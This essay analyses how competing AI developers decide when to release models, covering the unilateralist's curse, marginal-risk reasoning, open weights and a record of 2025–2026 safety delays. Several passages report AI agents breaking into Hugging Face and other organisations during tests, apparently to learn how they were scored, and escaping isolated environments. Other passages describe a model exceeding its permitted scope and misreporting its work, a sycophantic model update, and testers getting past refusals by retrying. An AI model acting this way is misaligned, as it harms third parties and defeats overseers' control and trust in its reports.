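Sacks's reply that frightened companies should slow down is partly right. In the two-developer example, a company that put the risk above 1.54% would do better to wait even if its rival did not. A company that refuses to wait alone must therefore think the risk is lower than that, expect to lose more than $20 billion by falling behind, or expect to bear less of the harm. But at a risk of 0.5% or 1%, a company can sincerely want everyone to wait and still be unwilling to wait alone, so Sacks's advice would fail. It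 would also fail if the company believed that its rival's release would cause the same catastrophe anyway, as in Tan's model.

Tan predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", will not slow a race unless it changes what the parties stand to gain or lose. The incidents of summer 2026 partly test this prediction. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare, and Axios reports that OpenAI paused some of its own training. That is more restraint than Tan's model allows for. But much of the response was of the kind he thinks necessary, since the letter asks governments to change the conditions of the race.

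An agreement would have to let each company see that the others were keeping it. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), a preprint that models competing firms, finds that voluntary safety commitments can hold if rivals can observe and believe them. A company that learns a rival has postponed a release has less reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous concerns a different kind of information, news that a rival is about to catch up, which pushes a company to move faster. The auditors that companies agreed to appoint under the White House accord report to each company's own board, so they do little to reassure competitors.

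The form of the agreement matters too. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* also considers a rule that makes every firm wait for a fixed period between announcing a model and releasing it. A model's quality is fixed once it is announced, and firms respond to the rule by announcing sooner, so the public gets a worse model than it would have without the rule. A minimum quality standard avoids this problem because a firm gains nothing by announcing a model that would fail it. In the two-developer example, a standard that neither model could yet meet would keep both off the market without either company having to trust the other.

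## When one developer's release is enough

Developers could release dangerous models too often even if they did not compete. Suppose each developer would suffer the full harm of a catastrophe, gains nothing by being first, and wants whatever is best for everyone. Each still has to estimate the risk, and their estimates will differ. If any one developer can make a dangerous capability available to the world, whether that happens depends on the developer with the lowest estimate.

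### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. They compare it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that "a few rabbits could do little harm". The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

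Suppose that releasing a model would do more harm than good, and that each of *n* developers has a probability *q* of wrongly judging the release safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases the model is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

When *q* is 5%, this chance is 23% for five developers and 40% for ten.

Even a careful, unbiased developer can have a 5% chance of error. Suppose the true risk in the running example is 0.5%, four times society's threshold of 0.125%. If a developer's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and is typically wrong by a factor of 2.3, the estimate has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold. With ten such developers, there is a 40% chance that at least one will release, bringing the public $20 billion in benefits and an expected loss of $80 billion.

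One developer's excessive caution does not offset another's excessive optimism. If nine of ten developers hold a model back, the tenth can still release it, whether or not the nine are right that it is dangerous. As the number of developers grows, the average of their estimates of a model's safety becomes more accurate, but the most optimistic estimate moves further from the truth.

### Shared errors and open weights

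Real developers train their models in similar ways and use some of the same tests, so when one misses a danger, the others are more likely to miss it too. The table shows the chance of a wrong release when *q* is 5%. In the middle column, all the developers share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the other half.

| Developers | Independent judgements | Same judgement half the time | Always the same judgement |
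|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 23% | 5% |

When developers make the same errors, a wrong release is less likely, but if one happens, nobody is in a position to warn about it. Ten developers who always agree have a 5% chance of all releasing the dangerous model.

The formula fits open weights better than a paid service, which a company can withdraw. Bostrom and colleagues expect the curse to be milder when people can undo the action, although harm may occur before anyone notices the mistake. Suppose developers catch nine in ten mistaken releases in time to withdraw the model. With ten developers, the chance of a lasting mistake falls from 40% to 5%. If they publish the weights instead, the chance stays at 40%.

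Users of an open model can also remove its safeguards, though sometimes they have little need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China, occasionally refused hacking tasks when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it. The testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

### Ways to lift the curse

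Under the principle of conformity that Bostrom and colleagues propose, people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse.

Developers could start by sharing their evidence and reasoning before anyone releases a model. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Showing a competitor an unreleased model could give away trade secrets, and circulating the details of a dangerous capability may be dangerous too. People also often still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

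A developer can also correct its own judgement without consulting the others, much as a sensible bidder offers less than they think an item is worth. Its decision matters only if all the others hold back, since otherwise the capability will become available anyway. It should therefore ask what it would believe if every other developer had judged the release too dangerous.

Suppose a developer initially thinks a release is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each developer's tests pass 80% of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones. If the model passes the developer's own tests, the developer can be 94% confident that the release is safe. But if four other developers have run independent tests and the model failed all four, that confidence should fall to 3%. If those four relied on a single shared test, their results count as one, and confidence should fall only to 77%.

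Competing companies can make this correction without reaching an agreement or revealing secrets. But a company that makes it alone loses sales and achieves little. If one of ten developers stops acting on its own judgement, the chance of a wrong release falls only from 40% to 37%.

Developers could make a mistaken release much less likely by letting a majority decide, even if they kept their own opinions. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this policy as "comply in action, defy in thought". If five developers each had a 5% chance of error, a majority would wrongly approve the release about 0.1% of the time. If each decided alone, there would be a 23% chance that at least one would release it.

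American microbiologists did something similar in 1974. They agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines. The scientists had few products to sell, since the biotechnology industry barely existed. AI companies that agreed to withhold products might break competition law, so they would probably need an exemption like the one Friedman suggests for sharing safety practices.

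They would also have to decide who votes. A vote among developers would leave out people who never built such models because they thought them too dangerous, as well as the public, which would bear most of the harm. And a company might vote while intending to ignore any result it disliked.

If a real vote is impossible, each developer can imagine one and release the model only if it thinks most of the others would approve. This helps even when the guesses are imperfect, as long as the most optimistic developers realise they are unusually optimistic. A company convinced that it is more responsible than its rivals may not realise that it is unusually optimistic, or may dismiss their objections.

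Government approval is the most practical way to bind competing companies, because one decision replaces many. But national laws can recreate the curse among countries, since the most permissive country then decides for the world. Governments may also overlook the releases that matter most. In August 2026, the White House's new voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

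### Objections to deference

Requiring everyone's consent would create the opposite problem. If ten developers had to approve a release and each had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, they would block a good release about 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. An agreement to slow AI development would have the same weakness if it took effect only after every leading developer signed.

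Deference can also entrench a mistaken consensus. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had imagined a vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this against them. They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. Past societies may also have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful counterweight.

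*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), a blog post, suggests that some people might already conform enough unconsciously to cancel the curse, in which case a deliberate rule would make them defer too much. That seems less likely among AI developers, because competition pushes them towards release, and a company that copies its rivals may rush as they do.

Still, a consensus against publishing weights could be wrong. Open models let organisations keep their data private and make some kinds of safety research possible. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in.

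### "Others will release it anyway"

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a chain reaction in uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues add that he later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

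AI developers reason in a similar way when they consider marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what would happen anyway through other models and tools. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety plans of 13 organisations and found that at least six, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic wrote in its plan at the time that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

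This reasoning can be sound. Suppose criminals can already download a model that gives them a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe in the running example, and a second, equally capable model would raise this to 1.05%. The second release adds only 0.05 percentage points, well below society's threshold. But the increase is this small only if the criminals know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using the two together. The second company must also judge its rival's capabilities and safeguards correctly, and Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to assess even their own.

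The marginal risk of another release is larger when the harm comes from accidents rather than criminals. If one chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second with the same fault will harm additional people because it reaches more users. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing both roughly doubles the chance of an escape.

The reasoning fails badly when several developers rely on it at once. Suppose five developers each have a model ready. The first release would create a 1% risk of catastrophe, and each further release would add 0.02 percentage points. Each developer expects the others to go ahead, counts only the 0.02 points, and releases. The total risk is 1.08%, an expected loss of about $173 billion, but each developer has counted only $3.2 billion, or $16 billion across all five. Each correctly estimated the risk its own release added, but they could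 have avoided the whole expected loss if all of them had waited.

Meta's 2025 plan is open to the same problem. It treats a model as critically dangerous only if a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models at the same time, neither model would meet this definition, because the scenario could occur with the other one.

Williams and colleagues compare such companies to five asbestos mining companies that employed the same worker. Exposure at any two of the mines is enough to cause a fatal cancer, so each mining company can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at its mine. Courts in some places would still hold all five liable. A developer that weakened its safeguards because a rival had weaker ones might face similar treatment, especially because it could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

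Developers who discount the harm of a release because a rival would release anyway can also forget to discount the benefits. If a rival is certain to release an equivalent model, the public will get most of the benefits regardless. Much of what the developer's own release adds is revenue taken from the rival, which is worth a lot to the developer but little to society.

A rival's release is seldom certain. Suppose that a release carries a 1% risk, that further releases add no more risk, and that each of four rivals has a 20% chance of releasing a similar model if the developer waits. The chance that at least one of them will is 59%, so waiting still reduces the public's risk from 1% to 0.59%. That reduction of 0.41 percentage points is more than three times society's threshold.

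Even a developer without rivals can misuse marginal risk by comparing each model only with the previous one. Each increase in risk can look acceptable while the total keeps growing. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this and finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with existing AI or with the tools people had before AI. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, would reveal the growing total.

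### What one developer's restraint can buy

One developer's restraint will often delay a dangerous capability but not prevent it. If the developer keeps its weights private, the length of the delay depends partly on how quickly open-weight developers catch up. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate.

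The gap is wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI's tests that summer found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap also varies by skill. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, its GLM-5.3 model slightly outscored two leading closed models at finding vulnerabilities but remained behind both at exploiting them.

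Delaying a release by a few months can greatly reduce the expected harm. Suppose that a new hacking capability creates a 0.2% risk of the $16 trillion catastrophe for each month that criminals can use it before defenders have repaired the weaknesses it finds. Repairs take six months, so immediate release carries a 1.2% risk. If the developer instead gives the model only to defenders, and an open-weight rival catches up after four months, criminals have two months to use the capability before repairs are finished, and the risk is 0.4%. The delay reduces society's expected loss by $128 billion, even though criminals still get the capability.

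A developer that is unusually far ahead may gain more time by withholding its model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. Withholding a model could also slow competitors, since they cannot train on its answers. But if another company is only a month behind and releases its own model, most of the advantage disappears.

Defenders must also use the time well, and their fixes can help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users.

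An open-weight developer that holds back alone causes less delay, because others are close behind. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai published the weights of DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 between December 2025 and February 2026. On Epoch AI's index, the three models scored within two points of one another, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. If DeepSeek had withheld its model, people could have downloaded a comparable one from Moonshot eight weeks later.

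Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but waited two weeks to publish its weights, because the model had become better at finding security weaknesses than planned. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use the model in the meantime, according to Diario TI's *Z.ai presenta GLM-5.3 y aplaza sus pesos por una revisión de seguridad* (2026), but Z.ai could still have cut off their access.

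## What developers have done when caution was costly

Z.ai's two-week wait is one of several times since 2025 that a developer has held something back and cited safety as the reason. If developers' own stakes make them careful enough, they should also hold back when waiting is expensive. The table lists the main decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic, and its last column gives other possible motives for each decision, none of them proven.

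| What the company held back | For how long | Stated reason | What it gave up | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2025: the weights of an open model | 25 days | More tests before an irreversible step | Prestige, but few direct sales | Improving the model to match Chinese rivals |
| Anthropic, April 2026: general access to Mythos Preview | Open-ended | The model's hacking ability | Sales to most customers | Publicity, a shortage of computing power |
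| OpenAI, September 2026: GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities | Similar limits applied to its successor in November | A "critical" rating for hacking | Some sales for security work | Fear of lawsuits |
| OpenAI, September 2026: training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model got onto the internet | 11 days of progress | Avoiding more embarrassment |
| OpenAI, September 2026: GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, but a successor came out 50 days later | The model did not stay reliably within its instructions | Seven weeks' sales of an upgrade | Product quality, a meeting with President Trump the next day |
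| Anthropic, autumn 2026: general release of new frontier models | No end date given | Weak filters against misuse | Earlier launches | Public criticism, a shortage of computing power |
| Anthropic, November 2026: training of its next models | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment | Part of its lead | Influence over new laws, time to set up new computers |

### Open weights in 2019 and 2025

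OpenAI postponed its open-weight model for the second time in July 2025, days before its planned release. Altman wrote that the company needed more safety tests and did not know how long they would take. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, according to Silicon UK. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August. Before the release, it trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as a criminal might, and concluded that even this copy did not reach the level at which its safety plan required stronger protection.

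The delay cost OpenAI little revenue, because it was giving the model away, but it gave DeepSeek and other Chinese developers more time to win users. OpenAI may also have wanted the time for reasons other than safety. Aidan Clark, who led the work, said the team wanted a model it could be proud of "along every axis", which covers quality as well as safety. Altman had attributed the first delay, in June, to an unexpected research result. Moonshot published a strong open model, Kimi K2, in the same week as the second delay.

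OpenAI had waited much longer in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for almost nine months because it feared that people would use it for propaganda and spam. Critics accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI had no commercial product to protect at the time, so waiting cost it less. This fits the view that commercial cost determines how long a developer waits, although OpenAI also knew far less in 2019 about how people would misuse such models.

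### Models that can hack

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing, before any known harm from that model. But hackers had already misused an earlier one. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations.

Anthropic gave up sales by keeping its most capable model from most customers. It also got worldwide attention for a model that it presented as too dangerous for general use. If the model was expensive to run, having fewer users would also have saved scarce computing power. The restriction did not keep Anthropic out of this market for long. By November 2026 its range included a Mythos class with a line called Fable, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*.

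OpenAI slowed the launch of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model might reach the company's "critical" level for hacking, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A model at this level could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. On 3 September OpenAI began offering Astra to a limited set of organisations, and it planned to add paying ChatGPT customers and developers within days. It gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities.

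This kind of restriction is much cheaper than a delay. If blocking the hacking abilities costs the developer in the running example $500 million of its $10 billion gain, the developer, with $1.3 trillion to lose, would accept that cost to remove a 0.04% risk of ruin. It would wait six months only to remove a risk above 0.77%. Self-interest can therefore lead to many partial restrictions and few long delays. The restrictions protect the public only while users cannot get around them.

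### The model OpenAI withheld and the one it released

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model. A new test gave models difficult or impossible tasks and measured how often they went beyond their permitted target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Yet on 28 September, 25 days after the launch, OpenAI said it would not release an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not stay within its instructions well enough.

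Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that there was a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness". A model that gives up at the first obstacle is not very useful, but one that persists may break into a system to finish its task. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but it fell short in telling users what it had done.

Customers would have suffered from both faults, since a company that uses an agent does not want it to exceed its authority and then describe its work badly. The decision is therefore good evidence that developers withhold models with faults that customers would notice, but weaker evidence about how they handle dangers to other people. Waiting also cost OpenAI fairly little, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

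The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. OpenAI reported that it scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional tasks, and charged 20% less for it, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*. OpenAI again rated the model "critical" for hacking. It was also the company's first public model rated "high" for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI tightened its filters and monitored more for unauthorised actions.

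OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to launch by then. It was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic's shares were about to start trading, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. This does not prove that OpenAI hurried, and it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, on the day of release.

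### Anthropic's two pauses

On 30 November 2026, Amodei described two separate pauses, which some reports treated as one. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the software that detects and blocks misuse, which delayed some launches. It had also moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

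Only the pause on general release directly kept models from the public. Amodei called such delays costly but gave no figure. Scripps News notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. The pause may have applied only to larger advances, and Anthropic decides which models count. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Anthropic's staff lost some productivity under that restriction, which protected outsiders from a model that could have caused harm before release.

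Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

One analyst expected Anthropic's annualised revenue to rise from $81 billion at the end of October to about $89 billion by December, or roughly $4 billion a month. If the delay set all of that growth back by six weeks, annualised revenue would be roughly $5 billion to $6 billion lower than without the delay. This probably overstates the loss, since existing models can keep bringing in new customers. The loss would also begin only when the delayed model would have gone on sale.

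The delay also looks smaller beside how much Anthropic has recently sped up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, the company could stop all this work for six weeks of the year and still make nearly 1.8 times as much progress as in a full year at the old speed.

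In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress to slow the whole industry. Nolan reports that he suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before any company could use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day version. The two figures allow a rare comparison between what a developer will do alone and what it thinks everyone should do. Anthropic called its version an experiment and may lengthen it.

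The company also had political reasons to announce a delay. Voters had just elected a Democratic House majority that planned to regulate AI, and a company that had already slowed down could expect lawmakers to be more receptive to it. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares started trading. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer. The need to set up more secure computers might have delayed training anyway.

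### The market's reaction

Anthropic's shares, up 7% that morning, closed up 15.9%. The company's market value rose by about $190 billion that day, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investment site. If the delay caused a twentieth of that rise, it earned shareholders $9.5 billion, nearly as much as the developer in the running example gains by releasing early. Investors would then be rewarding caution, as the argument from self-interest predicts.

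However, several other things happened at the same time. MSCI, the index company, added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Investors were speculating that November's revenue had beaten expectations and that Anthropic would soon announce something about encryption. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Anthropic's shares had already gained about 11% the previous Friday, before Amodei published his essay. MarketBeat classed the training delay as bad news for the share price.

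It was only the shares' seventh day of trading, so there is little history to show how much they normally move in a day. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), published on the same German site, mentions a belief that companies putting safety before speed will fare better with regulators, but concludes that outsiders cannot tell what caused the rise. If the delay did raise the share price, it was not costly to shareholders, so it cannot show what Anthropic would do when caution loses them money.

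### Releases that went ahead

On 22 September 2026, ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. The launch fits the pattern from the previous sections, in which a company wants everyone to slow down but does not slow down alone. It broke no commitment, because Amodei had asked the industry to coordinate and had not promised to stop releasing models. The model must also have been nearly finished when he published the essay.

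The evidence of haste at OpenAI is more direct. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had given some testers only days to examine its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That may be true of routine checks, but automation does not help much with finding a danger that nobody has thought to look for.

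Later that month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged some of them in delusions and risky decisions. Some expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but trials with users had gone well and OpenAI trusted those results. It began withdrawing the update within four days and later admitted that it had made the wrong call. OpenAI made this mistake without ignoring a proven danger, since the only evidence it had against release was a vague worry.

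Altman has defended releasing models as a way to learn about them. In a 2025 interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, he accepted that AI's risks are real but said that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". The GPT-4o update partly supports his view, since OpenAI learned of the fault quickly and could correct it. His approach suits frequent, modest harms from a paid service, but it is a poor way to learn about a catastrophe or about a model whose weights are already public.

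Several developers have released models without publishing the results of their safety tests:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. It called the initial release experimental and said that it had tested the model beforehand.
- xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X. It published a report on the model's safety six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities before the launch.
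- DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 with a paper that reported no tests for dangerous capabilities. It added a safety assessment when the journal *Nature* published a revised version that September.

OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. These omissions don't prove that any company skipped the tests themselves. But publishing a summary of finished tests is a much smaller burden than a six-month delay, and the companies did not always do even that. California's SB 53 has since required the largest developers to publish such reports.

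Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children from ordinary photographs. xAI restricted the feature in stages, and only after a public outcry, while regulators in several countries investigated and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the service. Most of the victims were not the customers making the images, so the harm was an external cost in the strict sense. Fear of a public and regulatory backlash had not stopped xAI from releasing the feature.

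### Before and after the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown weakness in its servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. After an investigation, METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, mainly, it appears, to find out how their test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations.

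Two of the decisions in the table, OpenAI's delay of its open-weight model and Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, came before the model concerned had caused any known harm of the kind the decision was meant to prevent. Most of the restraint since July has followed incidents. OpenAI based its new test for GPT-6 Astra partly on the Hugging Face break-in and rejected GPT-6.1 Astra for a similar fault. Anthropic's training delay had no single trigger, but it came four months after the company admitted its own break-ins.

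OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September because a research model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the pause to 2 September, but an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October would have begun on 20 September. The company then set teams of agents to attack its research systems. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape from isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws and cut off internet access for frontier training before resuming it.

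The pause lasted only 11 days and clearly made OpenAI's systems safer. But the same weaknesses had existed before the incident, and OpenAI could have looked for them then. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Developers evidently respond to damage they can see, but this helps prevent a catastrophe only if smaller accidents give warning first.

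A more cautious release policy would not have protected Hugging Face either, because OpenAI's agents attacked it during a test. Only limits on training, testing and internal use reduce that danger, and outsiders find it especially hard to check whether a company follows them.

### How much the record leaves out

Developers announce their delays but not their hasty releases, which can make them look more cautious than they are. Suppose that developers ought to delay release in 40 cases but do so in only 8. If they publicise all 8 delays and journalists discover 4 of the hasty releases, developers will appear to have been cautious in two-thirds of the known cases, when the true figure is one-fifth. Some caution may also go unrecorded, since a company can abandon a dangerous model before anyone outside has heard of it.

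Developers can withhold bad news for months. KTVU reports that in September 2026, only after the Wall Street Journal enquired, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability. Outsiders may learn more now that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture access to its models similar to an employee's. How much these evaluators can tell the public will depend on the terms of that access.

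A delay of a few weeks is also weak evidence of what a developer would do if caution meant losing its lead. If the cost of waiting in the running example is proportional to time, six weeks cost the developer $2.3 billion. With $1.3 trillion to lose, it would wait that long to remove a 0.18% risk of ruin. The same delay would cost society $4.6 billion in total, but society should accept it to remove a risk of only 0.03%. A company could therefore make a delay like Anthropic's whether its threshold was exactly right or six times too high.

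Amodei estimates that American developers are only six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so Anthropic could lose its place at the frontier if it delayed that long. He wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop", but nothing has yet tested that promise. OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra within 50 days. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have let a rival take a lasting lead for the sake of safety.

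No release has yet caused a catastrophe, but that is little evidence that developers have been careful enough. Suppose that releasing the next Astra model in September would have carried a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, that seven weeks of further work reduced the risk to 0.2% for a November release, and that six more months would have removed the rest. Society should have wanted OpenAI to wait those six months. Yet the November release had a 99.8% chance of ending without a catastrophe, and a September release would have had a 99.5% chance.
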